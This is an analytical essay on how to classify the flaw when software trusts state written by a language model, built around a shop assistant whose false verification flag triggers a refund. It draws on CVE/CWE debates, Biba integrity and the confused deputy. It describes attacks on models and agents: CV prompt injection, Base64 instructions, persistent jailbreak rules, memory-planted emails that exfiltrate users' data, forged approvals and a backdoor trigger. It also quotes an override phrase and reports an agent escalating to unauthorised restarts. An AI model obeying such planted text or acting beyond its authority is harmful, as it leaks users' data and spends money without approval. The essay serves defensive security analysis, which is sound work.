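Others think the existing system already loses information. The security company Zafran argues in *No CVE, No Problem* that the lack of CVE-like identifiers for AI-specific problems slows the path from discovery to fix. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) propose a separate process, "Coordinated Flaw Disclosure", because issues in machine-learning models have to meet a standard of statistical validity (one bad answer may prove little) and because concerns such as bias go beyond what people usually mean by a security vulnerability.

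Both are good reasons to treat a biased model differently, but they don't apply to the refund. The payment job will pay every time the flag is true, so demonstrating the flaw doesn't require statistics, and an unauthorised payment is a security matter by any definition.

Vulnerability reporting is patchy whichever label a flaw is given. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined the policies of 264 vendors and found that 36% provided no channel for disclosure and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI-related risks. Someone who treats a trust failure as an ordinary software bug may have somewhere to report it, but if they treat it as an AI problem, it is often unclear from the vendor's policy whether it is in scope.

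### A prompt has no parameterised query

This view relies on comparing prompt injection to SQL injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published an objection to that comparison in December 2025, titled *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, calls the comparison dangerous and says many colleagues with web security experience assume the two are alike.

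He grants that prompt injection looks like SQL injection. A recruiter's system might tell a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and a candidate might hide text in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The candidate's data then acts as an instruction, as user input does in SQL injection.

Prompt injection is harder to fix than SQL injection. Parameterised queries solve SQL injection at its root by separating data from instructions, and certain ARM processors enforce a similar separation in hardware by tagging memory with its purpose. Prompts have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions or mark a passage as data, but in David C's view these methods add the distinction on top of a technology that only predicts the next token, or piece of text. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed and that organisations should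 manage it as a remaining risk.

He worries that teams that miss this may expect prompt injection to have as complete a fix as SQL injection, and build applications that depend on one. By his account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after SQL had become a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of compromises to produce better defaults.

The objection is convincing, but it concerns only text entering the model. Someone who holds the conservative view can accept it and still argue that the application controls what happens to the output. Even if nothing can stop a hidden instruction in a PDF from changing the model's answer, the application can escape that answer before showing it in a browser and pass a model-generated customer name to the database as a parameter. Unlike the model's input, these boundaries have enforced rules, because ordinary code receives the output.

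David C's own recommendations are compatible with this reply. He advises designers to focus on deterministic safeguards, meaning checks outside the model that always apply, and to spend less effort trying to keep malicious content out. He also warns against blocking phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword an attack endlessly. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang give an example of such a safeguard. The model may propose a database query, but a schema validator and a policy engine, which applies fixed rules about what the application permits, should decide whether the query runs.

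That second component matters because parameterised queries protect only the values inside a command. In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's example of a request to dump the users table, the model writes the whole command, which is well formed and contains nothing to escape. Treating that output as hostile therefore means checking whether the customer is authorised to read the table, rather than cleaning the output.

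The simplest rule David C mentions comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from a party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the shop's assistant could do only what the customer can do once it had read her message. The customer can't mark herself as verified, so the assistant couldn't either, and the false flag would never reach the payment job.

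That rule would have prevented the refund whatever caused the false flag, without neutralising or validating anything in the record. The reply to the NCSC therefore succeeds, but it departs somewhat from the view it was meant to defend. "Treat the output as untrusted" was originally advice about dangerous characters, but applied to the refund it means limiting who is allowed to do what.

### Where the fault lies when the model misbehaves

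The reply puts responsibility on the application. The people who run the CVE register have been moving in the same direction, although they took some time to say so. In January 2025, an AI working group was still trying to clarify when an AI-related vulnerability should have a CVE number, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2025). Later that month the group was working on AI terminology and guardrails for assigning numbers. It published a blog post on 18 February and asked for feedback, particularly from other AI groups and the organisations that assign the numbers.

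By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook for organisations that release AI-enabled products, covering problems such as prompt injection and flaws in how software loads saved models. According to the CVE Board, the group emphasised that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The discussion also covered the need for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits.

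In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA divides most proposed CVEs for models into three kinds. Some describe flaws in the software around the model, and those deserve a CVE for that software. Others describe tampering with weights or training data, which supply-chain security should track. The rest describe statistical behaviour, such as memorising training data, which in NVIDIA's view doesn't meet the CVE definition of a vulnerability.

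NVIDIA also compares attacks on models to blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts data one bit at a time. The database works as designed throughout, and the flaw is in the application that let the attacker query it. NVIDIA says that a model under attack likewise performs inference as designed, and that the application has failed to control access or to detect malicious queries.

NVIDIA proposes deciding whether a model should have a CVE by asking two questions. The first is whether the model has failed in its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is specific enough to that model that a CVE would help users find and fix it. The second question separates the documented cases fairly well. The record for Codex lists which versions to replace, and OpenAI could fix the flaw without changing the model. A record stating that a particular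 model can produce an unsuitable folder name would be true of every model, and users would have no fix to install.

In *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, the security company Palo Alto Networks favours integrating new AI vulnerability standards into trusted frameworks such as the CVE Program. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, considers it unclear whether the Program is ready to capture AI-related vulnerabilities adequately. Both positions are compatible with keeping application flaws in their existing classes, since the disagreement is mostly about attacks on models, such as poisoning.

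If the fault usually lies in the application, the label on the record has to name something the application did wrong. That favours the conservative view over any account that treats the model's unreliability as the weakness. It doesn't favour "poor validation" over "misplaced trust", because both are mistakes in application code.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger produces a particular behaviour. A register could track such a model as a distinct object. Suppose the shop's assistant ran on one, and a certain phrase always made it set `identity_verified` to true. The model might deserve its own CVE, and the shop should replace it, but the payment job would still pay the next customer who persuaded the new model to set the flag.

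## The view that trusting model-generated state is a new class

People who see a new class here blame the bad refund on letting one stage treat an earlier stage's interpretation as fact. The assistant guessed at what a stranger's message meant, and the payment job took that guess as proof of an identity check. This happened although nobody sent a malformed string and the payment job executed no injected command.

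*Unvalidated Trust*, a preprint by the independent researcher Dominik Schwarz, sets out this idea at greatest length. Schwarz contrasts ordinary software, which executes its code exactly as written, with language models, whose output depends on what they infer from context. He argues that one must ask not only what a user literally requested but also what the model inferred, how the inference spread to later turns or components, and when "that inferred intent" began "to function as authority". He calls it "trust inheritance" when components accept earlier outputs without checking them independently. Wu and colleagues likewise call the chat history of GPTs, which attackers can write to, a "trusted contextual state".

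Researchers who claim novelty often mean a new attack. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), for example, calls the gradual poisoning of an agent's memory "a new class of attacks". That alone wouldn't justify a new CWE entry, because a new attack can exploit an old mistake. A defender of this view has to show that developers are making a mistake the catalogues have not described.

### When an interpretation gains authority

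Schwarz collected 41 patterns and grouped them by the mechanism that makes each one possible, such as hiding an instruction in an encoding or setting a rule that lasts for a session. He tested 32 of them between 20 August and 10 September 2025, mainly with three commercial models: DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. He ran 50 or 100 trials per model, each in a fresh session.

In one experiment, the models' only task was to decode a sentence in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. When the prompt presented the task as a riddle, DeepSeek did more than decode the sentence in 35 of 100 trials, GPT-4o in 24 and Gemini in 8. When the prompt presented the same sentence as material for code analysis, no model did so in 300 trials. Whether the encoded text worked as data or as an instruction therefore depended on how the model interpreted the task.

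Another experiment tested whether users could set rules that persist through a session. A user stated a rule, tied it to a harmless word and asked the model to remember it. All three models followed a benign rule in all 50 sessions. When the rule called for output resembling a plan to steal data, Gemini followed it in all 50 sessions, DeepSeek in 16 and GPT-4o in none. DeepSeek never explicitly agreed to keep the rule, so a developer who checked only for such agreement would have missed those 16 sessions.

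This is limited evidence about applications. Schwarz disabled all tools and examined only text, and newer models have since replaced the ones he used. Nine of his patterns are theoretical and were not tested experimentally, including the one closest to the refund, "unverified trust propagation", in which one component trusts another without checking. The work is a single author's preprint, although two reviewers labelled at least a fifth of the trials in each experiment. Schwarz acknowledges that parts of his taxonomy overlap with known categories, and he considers the synthesis its main novelty.

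He recommends that developers treat decoded or transformed content as untrusted until something reclassifies it, attach provenance and permitted uses to each segment of context, and check again before anything enters a plan, a tool or a memory. These remedies apply directly to the shop. He describes a design called Countermind that would implement them, but he has not yet evaluated it.

*Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (Lazer, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested the step between components that Schwarz left untested. It compared four agent frameworks, LangChain, LangGraph, AutoGen and OpenClaw, all running GPT-4o-mini. In one of its twelve experiments, a component with no access to files decoded a Base64 message, and the application automatically passed the result to a second component that could create files. In all four frameworks, the second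 component created the file requested in the message, though in LangChain a decoding error changed the file's name.

Restricting the first component did not help, because the second accepted the first's output as a legitimate request. This is trust inheritance in a working system. But the message contained an instruction, so someone who holds the conservative view can still call this injection.

### False claims in an agent's memory

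Lazer and colleagues also ran two memory experiments, which would fall under Memory and Context Poisoning in OWASP's agentic list. These are more like the refund case because the planted text consisted of false claims.

For the session experiment, the researchers inserted fabricated claims from 12 operational domains into the conversation history. The claims looked like recaps, handoffs, emergency notices or reviews of past incidents. They then asked questions and counted how often an answer repeated the false claim. For the persistent experiment, they built a long-term memory of 84 true and 72 false records, which the agents searched before answering. The table gives percentages, averaged over three runs.

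| Framework | Session: repeated the false claim | Session: accuracy on clean data | Persistent: repeated the false claim | Persistent: accuracy on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | 78.0 | 87.5 | 47.6 | 28.7 |
| LangGraph | 92.6 | 90.7 | 49.3 | 33.3 |
| AutoGen | 92.8 | 90.3 | 48.3 | 31.5 |
| OpenClaw | 66.9 | 61.3 | 45.1 | 24.1 |

In the session experiment, no framework produced a false claim that the researchers had not planted. Over three consecutive questions, agents repeated the planted claims from 60.4% (OpenClaw) to 95.8% (LangGraph) of the time.

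Having a model review the answer did not reliably help. The LangGraph setup verified its draft answer, and the AutoGen setup had one agent criticise another's response, but these two setups repeated false claims most often. OpenClaw also had a verification step and repeated them least. A verifier that reads the same false history presumably has little to check it against. OpenClaw's lower rate isn't clearly an advantage, since it also gave the fewest correct answers on clean data.

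The persistent results are harder to interpret. All four frameworks used the same search index, which returned poisoned records at a rate of 82.3%, but fewer than half of the answers repeated the false claims. An agent can therefore retrieve a false record without accepting it. However, accuracy was at most 33.3% even on clean data, so these agents generally used their memory poorly. The study also depends on one small model and an automatic measure of whether two statements mean the same thing.

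Lazer and colleagues separate these results from failures of authorisation. An agent that repeats a false claim from its memory uses no forbidden tool and opens no protected file, because it is allowed to read its memory and answer questions. The failure is in the integrity of the information. In an authorisation failure, the system acts without approval from anyone entitled to give it. The researchers also tested for authorisation failures, using a message that falsely claimed a trusted reviewer had approved the creation of a file. In the unprotected setup, all four frameworks created the file.

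The refund involves both kinds of failure. The false flag is an integrity failure, and it leads to an unauthorised payment only because the payment job treats the flag as proof. The memory experiments measure only the integrity failure, since no answer in them released money or granted access. The 92.8% figure therefore shows how readily one setup repeated false claims from its history. It does not measure how often such claims cause applications to make bad security decisions. The forged-approval experiment includes both failures, but Lazer and colleagues classify it as a problem of identity and authorisation, which security engineers have dealt with for decades.

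### State without a fixed grammar

Ordinary code can reject input that doesn't fit a database column's type or SQL's grammar, but a sentence in an assistant's memory has no type or formal grammar to check. If developers cannot write a rule that separates good state from bad, they cannot follow the advice to "validate it properly", and calling the failure poor validation would be misleading.

*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) develops this argument in a study of ChatGPT Apps, third-party programs that run inside a ChatGPT conversation. There were 888 of them by May 2026. Apps in the same conversation share its context, so the model can find a flight with one app and add it to a calendar with another. A documented function also lets an app post its own message into the shared context, for example to ask the model for a summary. The researchers found 75 apps that used this function.

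They built two apps, an attractions finder and a hotel-booking app, and never published either. In their scenario, a user planning a trip to Tokyo asks the attractions finder for viewpoints. The app returns a genuine list but also posts a message saying that the user really needs hotels in Osaka. When the user later asks for a hotel, the model sends `Osaka` to the booking app, which correctly returns hotels there. In another version, the posted message made the model call the booking app immediately, without a request from the user.

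Both versions worked on all six ChatGPT models tested, although one model needed different wording. The researchers report whether the attack succeeded on each model but not how often, so its reliability is largely unknown. Two undocumented settings could hide the posted message from the user and give it the priority of a system instruction, but the attack did not need them.

Wang and colleagues compare this with Android, where the operating system can check a message between apps by its type, sender and permissions without acting on what the message means. They argue that no fixed rule can distinguish an ordinary list of Osaka hotels from the same list with a remark that the user prefers Osaka for all future searches. Only another language model could judge the remark, and it would have to read the text, which could influence its judgment. They conclude that separating the apps' contexts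 would reduce the problem but could not eliminate it.

That is a real difference from older systems, and it extends the NCSC's point about prompts to everything a model later rereads. But it doesn't explain the refund, because a flag that can only be true or false has a strict grammar. `Osaka` is likewise a valid location. The payment job and the booking app both lack information about where the value came from.

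An application can record that information in an ordinary structured field, even when the content is prose. Lazer and colleagues did something close to this in the protected version of their forged-approval experiment. A separate reviewer issued a record with the approved action, the file name and a request number, and a coordinator checked those fields before anything ran. The forged approvals failed in all four frameworks. Because the application no longer accepted prose as approval, it didn't need a rule for recognising dishonest prose.

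The argument from grammar is therefore strong where a model has to act on free text, as in most conversations. It is much weaker where ordinary code makes the security decision, because the developer can choose what that code accepts as proof.

### Influence that lasts and spreads

*Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes memory manipulation from ordinary prompt injection because manipulated memory can keep affecting the agent across turns or sessions. A later user request may contain nothing suspicious, since the harmful text is already in the agent's memory.

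In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) measured how long such influence can last. They simulated an assistant that reads and sends email and remembers things between sessions. An attacker sends it one email with a hidden instruction, and the assistant saves the instruction to memory when it reads the inbox. The instruction has no effect until the user mentions a sensitive subject, such as health or tax. The assistant then emails the attacker what the user wrote. An automated search improved each attack email over up to 40 rounds, and the researchers tested the best emails on conversations the search had not used.

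The researchers tried four kinds of memory:

- an explicit list of facts about the user
- Mem0, a memory system in which a second model extracts facts from each conversation
- a searchable store of past conversation fragments
- a sliding window that keeps the most recent text

After 100 harmless sessions, the attack still succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro in 80% to 100% of trials, depending on the type of memory. Against GPT-5-mini, it succeeded in 15% of trials with the explicit list and in 60% to 85% with the other types. Without memory, an assistant leaked the data in 5% of trials with Gemini and in none with GPT-5-mini, so memory accounts for most of the risk.

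Das and colleagues also explain how the attacker's text gains authority once it is stored. When the assistant reads an email, the text arrives as tool output, which some defences teach models to distrust. But the application inserts saved memories into the system prompt, where developers put their own instructions and which models trust more.

Persistence alone is a poor reason for a new class, because longer-lasting damage makes a flaw more severe without changing the mistake behind it. CWE-79, for example, covers cross-site scripting whether or not the website saves the malicious script and shows it to later visitors. Wang and colleagues compare their attack to DNS cache poisoning, in which an attacker plants a false entry in a shared store of internet addresses. The comparison conveys the danger well, but it also shows that attackers were corrupting shared, lasting state long before language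 models existed.

A better version of the argument is that a model can change a value while an application stores it. A saved script stays the same until the website displays it, whereas a memory may change because models summarise and rewrite. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes compaction, in which a model condenses earlier content without distinguishing trusted from untrusted sources and writes the result to memory. A stranger's claim and the user's own statement can then end up in one sentence. An agent that turns a completed task into a reusable skill can similarly mix legitimate steps with ones that an attacker led it to take, because it cannot tell them apart.

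On this version of the view, it matters more that an influence's origin disappears than that the influence lasts. Das and colleagues' tests of defences support that emphasis. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 sessions.

| Memory | No defence | Entries limited to 80 characters | No saving after the assistant reads untrusted content | Source labels, with sending blocked |
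|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit list | 85 | 85 | 0 | 0 |
| Mem0 | 80 | 20 | 5 | 0 |
| Searchable store | 85 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Sliding window | 100 | Not applicable | 0 | 0 |

The length limit restricts the form of a memory, and attackers could respond by writing shorter instructions. It made no difference with the explicit list. The last two defences, which depend on where information came from, stopped nearly every attack. The length limit is only one crude check on form, though, and a more sophisticated one might do better.

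The source labels made the assistant much less useful. It could not send email in any session in which it had read the inbox or retrieved a memory labelled as untrusted, so it could no longer read a message and reply to it. Average success on ordinary tasks fell from 74% to 51% with the explicit list and from 99% to 71% with the searchable store. The guarantee also fails if an agent copies untrusted content into a memory without the label, which could easily happen during compaction.

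### Most of these experiments begin with an injection

The conservative view has a simpler explanation for much of this evidence, which is that injection causes the failure and memory only stores the injected text. Every Trojan Hippo attack starts when the assistant reads a crafted email. Wang and colleagues call their attack a variant of indirect prompt injection. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), which studies forged records of an agent's earlier reasoning, assumes that the attacker can already write to the memory store. If an attacker can do that, the obvious weakness is whatever gave them write access.

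The source labels partly support the view that trusting model-generated state is a new class. With them, the application does not send the user's data, even though the assistant still reads the email and can still save the injected instruction. Developers can therefore prevent the loss even when the first defence has failed. This is evidence that the undefended system contains a second mistake, but not that the mistake is new.

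Wang and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. OpenAI ruled the findings out of scope for its bug bounty programme because the programme treated prompt injection as model behaviour and not as a platform vulnerability. The researchers believe this decision reveals a missing category for flaws in a platform's architecture that let one party interfere with another. Their complaint is reasonable, but a bounty programme's scope defines what a company will pay for, so it is weak evidence about which kinds of weakness exist.

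A more serious difficulty for this view is that none of the four main studies tests the whole failure in isolation. A clean test would need a false but well-formed value, no injected instruction, and a security decision that relied on the value. Schwarz's experiments, Trojan Hippo and the attack on ChatGPT Apps all use injected instructions. The memory experiments by Lazer and colleagues use false claims, but no security decision follows from them. The forged approval in the same study does lead to an unauthorised action, but the message containing it also includes an instruction to bypass verification.

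### False state without an attacker

Cerruti and colleagues came closest to a clean test of this view with experiments in which models wrote false permissions into memory without an attacker. If that can happen, preventing injection cannot be a complete solution.

Other work describes how such errors persist and accumulate. *KEEPER* (2026) uses the term "self-consistency bias" for an incorrect claim that survives as a model repeatedly rewrites its own memory. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which stored content shapes an agent's next actions, and the agent's new experience shapes what it stores. *Taming OpenClaw* gives an example of small errors that accumulate over a long task. An unconfirmed request to inspect a system escalated into unauthorised configuration changes and restarts, until the system was inaccessible.

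*MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in the memory of an agent that handles images and text, then traced their effect on its answers. The wrong values raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and 80% of them were still in memory when the dialogue ended. Of the resulting wrong answers, 97% cited the distorted record. When the model had to diagnose these failures without feedback on its answer, it reported no error in two thirds of cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the failures to the answering stage, because the record seemed to support the answer.

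The researchers planted those errors, so the figures show what happens after a mistake but not how often models make one. The control in the session experiment by Lazer and colleagues doesn't measure that rate either. No agent produced the false claims unprompted, but those were specific fabrications that a model would be unlikely to invent, and the control would not have counted an ordinary misreading of an ambiguous note.

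One objection is that ordinary programs corrupt their own records too. A bug in a billing system can mark an unpaid invoice as paid, and nobody proposes a new class of weakness for it. CWE also has an entry for model settings that produce too many errors (CWE-1434). An error that no outsider can exploit is a reliability problem and doesn't belong in a catalogue of security weaknesses.

The last part of this objection does not apply to the refund. A customer can benefit from a flag the model set by mistake, and one who notices the pattern can try to cause the mistake again. The comparison with the billing bug is harder to answer. The best reply is that a programmer can find and fix the bug, after which other programs can reasonably rely on the field. A better model would misread fewer messages, but no model can establish from a customer's message alone that she is who she claims to be, so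 relying on its flag would remain unsafe.

In its strongest form, the claim is that the developer lets a component establish a fact that it has no means of establishing, and another component then acts on that fact. This description covers the lie, the injected PDF and the model's own error. But it is no longer specific to language models, because it would equally fit a web form that let customers tick a box marked "identity verified".

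## The view that older weakness classes already cover it

A third view of the refund starts from a comparison with a web form that lets customers tick a box marked "identity verified", which would be a serious mistake but an old one. "Poor input validation" describes the refund problem badly, because the record passed every check on its format. But security engineers have had names for trusting the wrong source since the 1970s, so the mistake isn't new.

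Six older CWE entries could apply to trusting model-generated state. MITRE's AI view in CWE 4.20 includes none of them, so a developer who looks only there will miss them. They are easiest to understand through the example of a shop that doesn't use a language model.

### A price in a hidden form field

Suppose the shop sells its camera through an ordinary web page. The page contains a form, and the form contains a field that the browser doesn't display:

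`<input type="hidden" name="price" value="480">`

When a customer clicks "Buy", her browser sends the price field back with the order, and the server charges whatever amount it contains. The page is on her computer, so she can change 480 to 48 and buy the camera for a tenth of its price. The developer overlooks this because the shop's server wrote the price, which makes it seem like the shop's own data.

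The server could check that the price is a positive number with at most two decimal places, or that it is at least 20 dollars, and 48 would pass both checks. Comparing the field with the catalogue would expose the change, but a server that can look up the catalogue price doesn't need the field. The simplest fix is to charge the catalogue price and ignore the browser's value. OpenAI fixed Codex similarly, by taking the sandbox boundary from the user's session instead of from the model.

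The shop could also keep the field and attach a message authentication code, which is a short code computed from the price and a secret key. The customer doesn't have the key, so she can't produce a matching code for 48. This works because the shop set the price correctly and only needs to detect later changes. It would not help with the refund, because the flag was already wrong when the assistant wrote it, and a code would only prove that nobody had altered it since.

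### Six entries outside the neutralisation branch

The table gives an example of each mistake without AI. The parents are those in the 4.x releases.

| Entry | Mistake | Example without AI | Parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-345, insufficient verification of data authenticity | Accepting data without adequately checking where it came from or whether it is genuine | The server cannot tell a price it issued from one the customer typed | CWE-693, protection mechanism failure |
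| CWE-441, unintended proxy or intermediary | Passing on a request so that it seems to come from the program itself | A web server fetches a page from another company's private network for a stranger | CWE-610, externally controlled reference to a resource in another sphere |
| CWE-501, trust boundary violation | Mixing trusted and untrusted data in one structure | A session holds usernames from people who have logged in and people who have not | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
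| CWE-602, client-side enforcement of server-side security | Relying on the user's machine for a check that should protect the server | A script in the web page decides whether a discount code is valid | CWE-693 |
| CWE-642, external control of critical state data | Keeping security-critical state where unauthorised people can reach it | The hidden field holds the price | CWE-668, exposure of a resource to the wrong sphere |
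| CWE-807, reliance on untrusted inputs in a security decision | Basing a protection on an input that an untrusted party can change | A cookie records whether the visitor has logged in | CWE-693 |

CWE-610 and CWE-668 belong to the pillar CWE-664, so three of the six entries are under that pillar and three are under CWE-693. None of the six is under CWE-707, the neutralisation pillar, which contains the injection entries as well as CWE-1426 and, in the 4.x releases, CWE-20. MITRE's report of changes for version 5.0 lists altered links for CWE-345 and CWE-501 but none for the other four.

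The three entries under CWE-693 fit the refund better than missing authorisation (CWE-862) does. The payment job does perform a check, but the check relies on the wrong thing, and the three entries cover protections that exist but fail in this way.

MITRE's *CWE-807* has an example that closely resembles the `identity_verified` flag. A medical records program displays a patient's history if the visitor's browser sends a cookie called `authenticated`. The program sets this cookie only after the visitor enters a correct password, and the cookie expires after two hours. But cookies are stored on the visitor's machine, so anyone can set this one to 1 and skip the password. The entry also lists real products with the same flaw, including a content management system that gave administrator rights to anyone whose `login` cookie read "OK".

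CWE-807 dates from February 2010. An article from the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, ranked it sixth among that year's most dangerous errors. MITRE rates manual code review as highly effective at finding it, since a program usually contains few such decisions. Review is less effective when the security logic is spread across the program, and reviewers could miss the payment job for that reason.

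CWE-501 covers an earlier stage of the same problem. In an example from MITRE's *CWE-501*, a program copies a username from a visitor's request into the session before checking that the visitor has logged in. Later code could find the name there and treat the visitor as logged in. The shop's records have this weakness if clerks and the assistant write to the same `identity_verified` field, because the field doesn't show which values a clerk confirmed.

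This entry is already applied to language-model software. GCVE's *Trust Boundary Violation* lists 57 vulnerabilities under CWE-501, including one from April 2026 in the agent system OpenClaw. Text sent to an authenticated interface for waking the agent could enter the prompt as a trusted system message, when it should have entered as an untrusted event. The label fits without any change to the definition. But this flaw concerns text going into a model, not a value that came out of one, as with the refund.

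People interpret CWE-501 differently. CodeQL's *Trust boundary violation*, which documents a rule in GitHub's code scanner, applies the entry whenever a value passes from a less trusted context to a more trusted one. It attributes such violations mostly to unvalidated input. That reading covers the refund more easily, but it also restores some support for the conservative view.

### The confused deputy

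The programmer Norm Hardy described a related mistake in his 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. A company that sold computer time had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a system directory. The compiler needed to record usage statistics there, so the operating system let it write to files in that directory, which also held the company's billing records.

Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging output. One customer gave the name of the billing file. She had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the compiler destroyed the billing records.

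The file name was valid, and the operating system correctly checked the compiler's permission. The problem arose because the compiler acted for both the customer and the company, and used the company's permission to carry out the customer's request. It had no way to specify whose permission to use.

Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and carries permission to use it. Under this scheme, the customer passes the compiler a capability for her output file instead of its name. She has no capability for the billing file, so she can't pass one.

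The shop's assistant is a deputy of this kind. The customer doesn't have permission to write to the case record, but the assistant does, and it uses that permission to record her claim. The shop could adopt Hardy's remedy by having its identity service issue a token when it verifies a customer's identity. The assistant would attach the token to the refund request, and the payment job would check it with the service. A customer might still get the assistant to record that she was verified, but the assistant couldn't create a valid token.

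Wang and colleagues use the same term for their attack on ChatGPT Apps. They treat the model as the deputy because it decides which tools to call and with what arguments. They trace the problem to a context that mixes text from the user, the platform and every connected app without recording where it came from, whereas systems as old as Multics, from the 1960s, kept their users separate. They suggest partitioning the context, tracking provenance or adopting capabilities, all of which are old ideas. They also call their context poisoning a new class, which is consistent with this diagnosis because a new attack can exploit an old design mistake.

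CWE-441 is narrower than Hardy's idea of the confused deputy. Up to version 4.20, it covered a product that forwards a request to an outside party without preserving where the request came from, so that the product appears to be the source. Server-side request forgery (CWE-918) is one of its children, so if the Mattermost flaw was request forgery, as the conservative view holds, it was also a confused-deputy flaw.

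The refund only partly fits CWE-441. The assistant's record hides that the claim came from the customer, but the record goes to the shop's own payment job, not to an outside party. In CWE 5.0, MITRE reworded the description and removed "Confused Deputy" from the title, so an analyst should check the current wording before using the entry.

### Biba's integrity levels

Kenneth Biba formalized the underlying principle in 1977 in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*. Security models at the time dealt mainly with secrecy, or who may read data, whereas Biba's deals with who may influence it. His model gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, and a higher level means that others can rely on it for more. Under his strict policy, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it, so less reliable data cannot reach a higher level.

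That policy would be useless for a support assistant, which has to read messages from strangers. Biba also described a "low-water mark" policy, which allows a program to read anything but lowers the program's level to that of the least reliable data it has read. Biba wrote about operating systems, but the rule carries over to language models. If a model produces a value v from a context containing items c1 to cn, the value has the level

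`I(v) = min(I(model), I(c1), ..., I(cn))`

A decision that requires level r cannot safely be based on v when r > I(v), unless an independent check raises the level. The rule uses the minimum because any item in the context may have influenced v, and one unreliable item is enough to make v wrong.

Three levels are enough for the refund:

- Level 0 is text that people outside the shop can write.
- Level 1 is the model's own judgment, which no outsider controls directly but which can be mistaken.
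- Level 2 is the developer's instructions and any record that only an authorised service or member of staff can write.

The assistant's context contains the instructions (2), the order record (2) and the customer's message (0), so the flag has level min(1, 2, 2, 0) = 0. Sending money requires level 2, so the payment is unsafe. The result would be the same if the false claim had come from an attached PDF, which is also level 0.

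Suppose the assistant reads only the instructions and the order record, and misreads the record. No outsider is involved, and the level is min(1, 2, 2) = 1. The payment requires level 2, so it is still unsafe. Under the rule, the lie, the injection and the model's error therefore have the same diagnosis.

A check raises the level of only the data it examines. If the identity service confirms who the customer is, the shop can treat the identity as level 2, but the $480 amount stays at level 0 until the payment job compares it with the order. The check must also be independent. If a second model reads the same conversation, its answer is also level 0, however carefully its developer words the prompt.

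The application must store the level with the value. When a saved memory later enters a new context with its level still attached, it lowers the level of whatever the model writes next. The refund record has no place for a level, so the payment job treats a level 0 value as level 2. Hu's "verification-status laundering" is the same loss of a label.

The rule also explains why OpenAI could still let the model choose the working directory in Codex. A path chosen by the model can be safe as the place where a command starts, which requires little integrity if the sandbox limits the damage, but unsafe as the sandbox's boundary, which requires the user's authority.

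The main drawback is that levels fall easily and rarely rise. Once an assistant has read one email from a stranger, everything it writes is at level 0, even if the email only asked about opening hours. The source labels that Das and colleagues tested made their assistant less useful for the same reason. Splitting the work between contexts would help, but only for tasks that don't need the untrusted text.

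Language models make this drawback worse. In ordinary code, a developer can often trace which inputs affect a variable and take the minimum over those alone. With a model, no one can reliably rule out that a given sentence influenced a given output, so the minimum has to cover the whole context. Supporters of a new class can fairly cite this difference, but it changes only how widely a developer must apply the old rule.

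### Whether a model counts as an outsider

Biba's rule covers the refund, but whether a CWE entry does depends on the entry's wording. Several of the six entries refer to clients, outsiders or unauthorised actors. The model is not obviously any of these, because the shop's developer chose it, wrote its instructions and runs it as part of the application.

CWE-602 fits worst. It covers servers that leave their protection to a client, usually software on the user's machine. Calling the assistant a client would stretch the word too far, even though the payment job arguably leaves the identity check to it. An attacker who controls a client can delete the check or send any value, but a customer can only try to persuade the assistant.

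Whether CWE-345 (Insufficient Verification of Data Authenticity) applies depends on what "authentic" means. The record is authentic in that the shop's assistant wrote it, but the claim inside it came from a customer with no authority to make it. The entry fits if the payment job should have checked where the claim came from. But a developer who reads the entry as a call for signatures would sign the record, which would not fix the problem.

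MITRE's *External Control of Critical State Data* defines CWE-642 as storing security-critical state in a location "accessible to unauthorized actors". The refund record is in the shop's own database, which the customer can't open. But she can change the record through the assistant, and the dispute is over whether that counts as access.

The entry's longer description, reproduced in Backslash Security's *External Control of Critical State Data*, supports the broader reading because it lists database records, settings files and environment variables among the places an attacker might modify. Copilot's approval settings and the variables that Cursor's agent changed fit this list well. GCVE's *External Control of Critical State Data* includes a warning that programmers may forget that someone can change environment variables before a privileged program starts, which is very nearly what happened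 in Cursor. One of Cursor's six labels, CWE-15, is also a child of CWE-642 in the main tree.

An older CWE-642 case, which didn't involve a language model, is even closer to the refund. According to GCVE's *CWE 642*, users of a software module called html-janitor could bypass its sanitisation by controlling a variable named `_sanitized`. In both cases, a flag recorded that a check had taken place, and the party that needed checking could set the flag.

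However, CWE-642 is a less convenient label than CWE-807 because it is a class. MITRE's *CWE-642* permits its use for real vulnerabilities only in limited situations after careful review. CWE-807 is a base, the level MITRE prefers for mapping.

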